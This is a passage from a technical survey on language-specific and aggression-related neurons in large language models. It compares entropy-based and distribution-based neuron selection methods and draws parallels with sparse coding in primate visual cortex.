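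Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears, but a disagreement about interpretation remains. Jin and colleagues associate spread-out activity with familiarity, while the hypothesis that recall is localised associates it with missing knowledge. Both could be right about different parts of the network. A few FFN neurons in the middle layers could retrieve a familiar fact, and the final layer could then spread the result over many coordinates. The correlations reverse at layer 8, as this explanation would require, but they account for less than 1 per cent of the variation and describe the residual stream rather than FFN neurons.

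None of these studies reports the concentration of both vectors for the same prompts. Brzezinka's experiment comes closest, because its code saves both the residual stream and the FFN scores for each question. Computing top-5% energy from the saved final-layer vectors would show whether invented names make the state more concentrated, as Jin and colleagues predict, and whether the FFN scores for the same names move in the opposite direction.

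## From concentrated firing to specialised neurons

An experimenter needs three further findings before calling the neurons of a concentrated layer specialised. First, each neuron must be selective, responding much more to some inputs than to others. Neuron 1849 in XGLM, which ranks first on every prefix, isn't selective. Second, each neuron's response must follow a stated property of the input, including on texts that weren't used to choose the neuron. Third, changing the neuron must affect what the model does with inputs that have that property more than changing random neurons would.

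Language is a convenient property to test, because labelled text is plentiful and it is easy to check which language a model answers in.

### Scoring one neuron across languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which has four steps:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record the share of tokens for which the neuron's value after the nonlinear function is above zero. In a gated FFN, this is the gate value, before the multiplication by u.
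2. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the result.
4. Keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that rarely fire in any language.

Here are the first three steps for one selective and one shared neuron:

| | French | German | Hindi | Entropy | e^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective neuron, share of tokens | 54% | 3% | 3% | | |
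| Selective neuron, after division | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Shared neuron, share of tokens | 60% | 57% | 63% | | |
| Shared neuron, after division | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 3.0 |

The last column is an effective number of languages.

A neuron that fires for only 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 per cent of tokens in three languages would also score 0.39, because the division removes the overall firing rate. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's firing probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the model's firing probabilities. That threshold is 51.5 per cent in their largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, so the selective neuron above would only just pass.

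A neuron belongs to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages can therefore still count as language-specific. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often for two of them and never for the rest has an entropy of 0.69, far below the maximum of 1.95.

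LAPE uses the same entropy formula as the layer measures, but computes it across languages for one neuron instead of across neurons for one input. Suppose the four inputs in Tables A and B are in four different languages. Every row of both tables has an entropy of 0. LAPE is 0 for all four neurons in Table A, where each fires for a different input, but it is ln 4, the maximum, for neuron 1 in Table B, which fires for every input. LAPE therefore excludes neurons that fire on every input, even if they dominate their layer.

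### Where language neurons are and what they do

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in LLaMA-2 70B, using seven languages. They then set the neurons for one language at a time to zero and asked GPT-4 to grade the model's answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the question | Unchanged | Random neurons off | Own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
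| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

The neurons clearly matter, but their language labels are imprecise. Switching off the French neurons lowers the Spanish score to 2.29, and switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French score to 2.57. Many of these neurons probably respond to something the two languages share.

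Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Aya Expanse models. In Llama-3.1, the first half of the network has few language neurons, and most are in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. In LLaMA-2 70B, by contrast, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the architecture or training data could explain the difference. The firing threshold may also contribute. It is the same for the whole model, so a layer whose neurons fire less often will supply fewer language neurons, however selective they are.

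At the 1 per cent cut-off, Llama-3.1 has 61 neurons for English, 284 for German, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Related languages share many of their neurons. Swedish and Danish share 290, about 70 per cent of each language's set.

These numbers are too small to have much effect on a layer's concentration. Even if all 681 Chinese neurons were in layers 17 to 28, they would average fewer than 60 per layer, or about 0.4 per cent of its 14,336 neurons. Unless their activations are unusually large, they hold a similarly small share of the energy. The participation ratio could then be the same for English and Chinese text even though different language neurons are active.

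To test whether the neurons control the output language, Gurgurov and colleagues asked the model six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language. They tried to make it answer in another language by changing that language's neurons, with or without switching off the neurons for the language of the question. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for Llama-3.1, using the 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy:

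| Change to the target language's neurons | On its own | With the question's language switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average activation in that language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace their activation with that average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from the average in other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Adding activation probably works better than replacing it because adding preserves the variation between tokens. Even the best method failed almost half the time, and success was more common for languages that are well represented in the training data. The test checked only the language of an answer, not its quality.

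English was hard to suppress. When the neurons LAPE had identified as English-specific were switched off, Llama-3.1 moved to Spanish, French or Russian in only a few cases. English might not depend on specialised neurons, or LAPE might have missed the ones it depends on.

### What the sign leaves out

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) supports the second explanation. It argues that LAPE discards useful information by recording only whether a value is positive. Suppose a neuron's gate value is always between 0 and 1 for German and Hindi, and between 2 and 3 for French. The value identifies French perfectly, but it is positive for every token, so the neuron gets the highest possible LAPE.

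The proposed replacement, the overlap coefficient, compares the full distributions for two languages. It is the area under both distribution curves, so it is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they don't touch. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 for one language and from 1 to 3 for the other, the coefficient is 0.5.

For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between languages in different groups is as small as possible. If this overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group.

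The researchers compared the two methods on seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced each selected neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages, then measured the rise in prediction loss. Per neuron, the target language's loss rose 4.9 times as much as with LAPE on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a standard set of translated sentences.

This comparison could favour the new method, because neurons with well-separated distributions move further when the experimenter replaces their values. A control makes that explanation unlikely. Moving random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

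The two methods differed most for English. Changing LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect on English text, while changing the new method's English neurons raised the loss by 1.47. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the new method's English neurons have a negative average value on English text, so counting positive values cannot show that they are selective for English.

The negative neurons also have a different role. Changing them switched the model's output from English to another chosen language in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for LAPE's English neurons. LAPE's neurons worked better for switches into English, succeeding in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the negative neurons.

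The new method found almost no neurons for Chinese alone. About 93 per cent of the neurons it associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese.

LAPE has a further weakness in gated models. It uses the gate value, but the second linear map receives the gate value multiplied by u. Gate values are positive about 25 per cent of the time, and this rate varies between languages. The product is positive about 50 per cent of the time in every language, so its entropy is close to maximum for nearly every neuron. The study measured selectivity as the damage to the target language divided by the average damage to the others. Choosing neurons by the product instead of the gate value reduced selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method.

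### Language or script?

A neuron that fires for Hindi might respond to the language, to its script or to a few common words. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet. They ran LAPE on the original and romanised versions, then computed the share of neurons selected for either version that were selected for both.

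This share was typically below 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B, although the words and their order were the same. Overlap with the English neurons was close to zero, so the model wasn't simply processing romanised text as English. Larger models showed the same separation, even though they could translate romanised text reasonably well.

Some of the mismatch could be noise, since two runs of LAPE won't select exactly the same neurons. But when Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence without changing the script, the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. Many of the neurons LAPE selects for a language therefore seem to respond more to its written form than to its grammar.

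The neurons still affect behaviour. Setting the Hindi neurons that survived shuffling to zero multiplied perplexity on Hindi text by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. When Verma and colleagues replaced the values of the Hindi neurons that appeared only for the original script with their English averages, perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value. The generated text showed that the model had switched to English, so the lower perplexity did not mean better Hindi, and the outputs need checking as well as the loss.

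Whether a neuron counts as selective also depends on how consistently it must respond. *Sharing Matters* gave models the same content in ten languages and classified each neuron as active for all, several, one or none of the languages. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every example in a task.

This result is compatible with LAPE, which is based on how often a neuron fires in each language. The selective neuron in the earlier example fires for French and neither of the other languages in 0.54 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 51 per cent, of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of it doing so ten times in a row is about 0.1 per cent. A neuron can therefore be selective on average without reliably indicating the language of a single token.

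Neurons can also be important without being specialised. In the same study, switching off the neurons active in all ten languages reduced task performance by up to 91.6 per cent.

### The same entropy for aggressive text

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same entropy to look for neurons that respond to aggressive text. Each neuron has only two firing rates, one for aggressive text and one for harmless text, so the entropy ranges from 0 to ln 2. The method selects the lowest-entropy neurons among those that fire more for aggressive text. It repeats this in seven languages, and the neurons selected in all seven form a shared core.

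Their system monitors the average positive activation of this core as the model writes. If the average rises above a level that harmless text rarely reaches, the system weakens the core neurons and steers the residual stream towards harmless text by adding a vector. If this doesn't bring the average down, the system returns a fixed refusal. For English prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell by 50.7 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.1 points in the instruction-tuned version, which was already much safer.

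These results show that the combined system works, but not how much the neurons contribute. A better test would be to weaken the neurons without the added vector or the refusal, and compare the result with that of weakening random neurons.

It is also uncertain which property of the texts activates the core. The aggressive texts come from an existing set of harmful questions, while a language model wrote the harmless ones, so the neurons could be responding to differences in topic or style. The texts in the other six languages are translations and would preserve many of these differences. The system also reduced the quality of news summaries in several models, which Basu and colleagues attribute to articles about violence or crime activating the core. This suggests that the core responds to violent subject matter even when the text itself is not aggressive.

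The definition also has no minimum firing rate, so a neuron that fires once for an aggressive text and never for a harmless one gets a perfect score of 0. Requiring a neuron to be selected in seven languages removes some of these chance selections, but a threshold like the one in LAPE would remove them more directly.

### Pseudosparse responses in the brain

Neuroscientists have measured both kinds of concentration in the same recordings. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) discusses recordings from two monkeys that viewed 806 images. The recordings covered 674 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. Excess kurtosis averaged 3.50 for one neuron across images (lifetime concentration) and 12.51 for one image across neurons (population concentration). An earlier study of the same region by Franco and colleagues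 had found the two equal.

The neurons may still have been selective despite the gap. Dong, Liu and Hu simulated 10,000 neurons that each responded to at most 100 or 200 of 2,000 images, and population kurtosis was still higher in most cases. They also found that kurtosis estimates could vary widely, so a single comparison is less reliable.

In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) describe how a population can look sparse even when the same neurons respond to every image. They simulated two populations with the same distribution of responses to each image, and therefore the same excess kurtosis of 1.705. Each image activated a different random set of neurons in one population, while every image activated the same neurons to the same degree in the other, a pattern they call pseudosparse coding.

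Their pseudosparseness index is the average correlation between the population's responses to every pair of images. It was 0 for the first population and 1 for the second. For the small tables used earlier, it is −0.33 for Table A and 1 for Table B. Table A's index is negative because the table has only four neurons. A table of the same kind with thousands of neurons would have an index close to zero.

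In 15 sets of recordings from macaque cortex, the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one animal, the neurons' average responses to natural images and to simple striped patterns had a correlation of 0.987, so some neurons were evidently more active than others whatever the animal saw.

A simulation suggests the main cause is uneven baseline activity, meaning neurons differ in how much they fire without a stimulus. Giving all the simulated neurons the same baseline reduced the index from 0.737 to 0.328. Widening the range of stimuli lowered it further, because some neurons respond to nothing in a narrow set. A study of language neurons that uses only one kind of text could have the same problem.

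*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reached a different conclusion after recording about 1,000 neurons in each of two macaques viewing 2,250 natural images. It measured each response as a change relative to the cell's own baseline, which removes much of the variation that Lehky and colleagues identify as the main cause of pseudosparseness. This choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement.

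#### What carries over to transformers

The pseudosparseness index is easy to compute from recorded FFN activations, and it directly addresses whether the same neurons have large activations for every input. Lehky and colleagues warn that dividing each neuron's response by its own average pushes the index artificially close to zero, so an experimenter should compute the index before doing this.

In a transformer, a high index does not necessarily mean that the population conveys less information, although Lehky and colleagues interpret the index this way. Suppose one coordinate out of 3,072 is always 1,000, and the others are independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The index is about 0.997, yet the other 3,071 coordinates can carry a great deal of information because a computer reproduces them almost exactly. In the brain, noise would hide more of these small differences.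 Recomputing the index without the largest constant coordinates would show whether the others also keep the same pattern.

The argument that sparse coding is efficient applies less well to transformers. A brain uses energy each time a neuron fires, but ordinary hardware does as much computation for a zero as for any other number unless the software skips the zeros, as it does in the models of Cetin and colleagues.

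Transformers are easier to measure than brains in that an experimenter can record every neuron. In the macaque recordings, average excess kurtosis for striped patterns was 2.24 with 66 neurons but −0.72 with only 10, because small samples rarely include the most active cells.

The negative English neurons also have a parallel in the visual cortex. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that use their full range of firing rates, with one visual feature raising their activity and another lowering it. In the study's mouse recordings, selectivity varied continuously across cells, which did not form separate sparse and non-sparse groups. If FFN neurons are similar, a cut-off such as LAPE's lowest 1 per cent is a practical choice rather than a natural boundary.

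### When no single neuron is selective

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons are a problem for LAPE and its successors, because a model can represent a property selectively across a group of neurons even when none of them is selective. For example, suppose three neurons respond to three languages as follows:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | (Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3) ÷ 2 |
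|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hindi | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron fires for two languages and has a LAPE of ln 2, or two effective languages out of three. But the combination in the last column, which corresponds to a direction in activation space, responds only to French. A later layer can compute this combination with a single set of weights. The direction cannot be detected from the participation ratio, which is 2 for each row.

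Switching off neuron 1 alone would affect both French and German, which might wrongly suggest that the model doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting the French direction from the activations would be a more specific test.

Gurgurov and colleagues may have seen an effect of polysemantic neurons. Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when they activated the neurons of almost any other language, and they suggest that some of those neurons have several functions. LAPE can't detect this, because it compares only average firing rates between languages. A neuron that LAPE identifies as French could also respond to a particular topic or punctuation mark within French text.

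Sparse autoencoders can be used to search for selective directions, because each feature they learn has its own direction and LAPE can score features as it does neurons. Verma and colleagues scored both neurons and features. The features depended on script at least as much as the neurons did, with little overlap between the features for original and romanised text at any depth. For several languages written in the Latin alphabet, the features were also more sensitive to word order than the neurons. Like a selective neuron, a direction labelled with a language may be responding to the script instead, so it needs the same checks.
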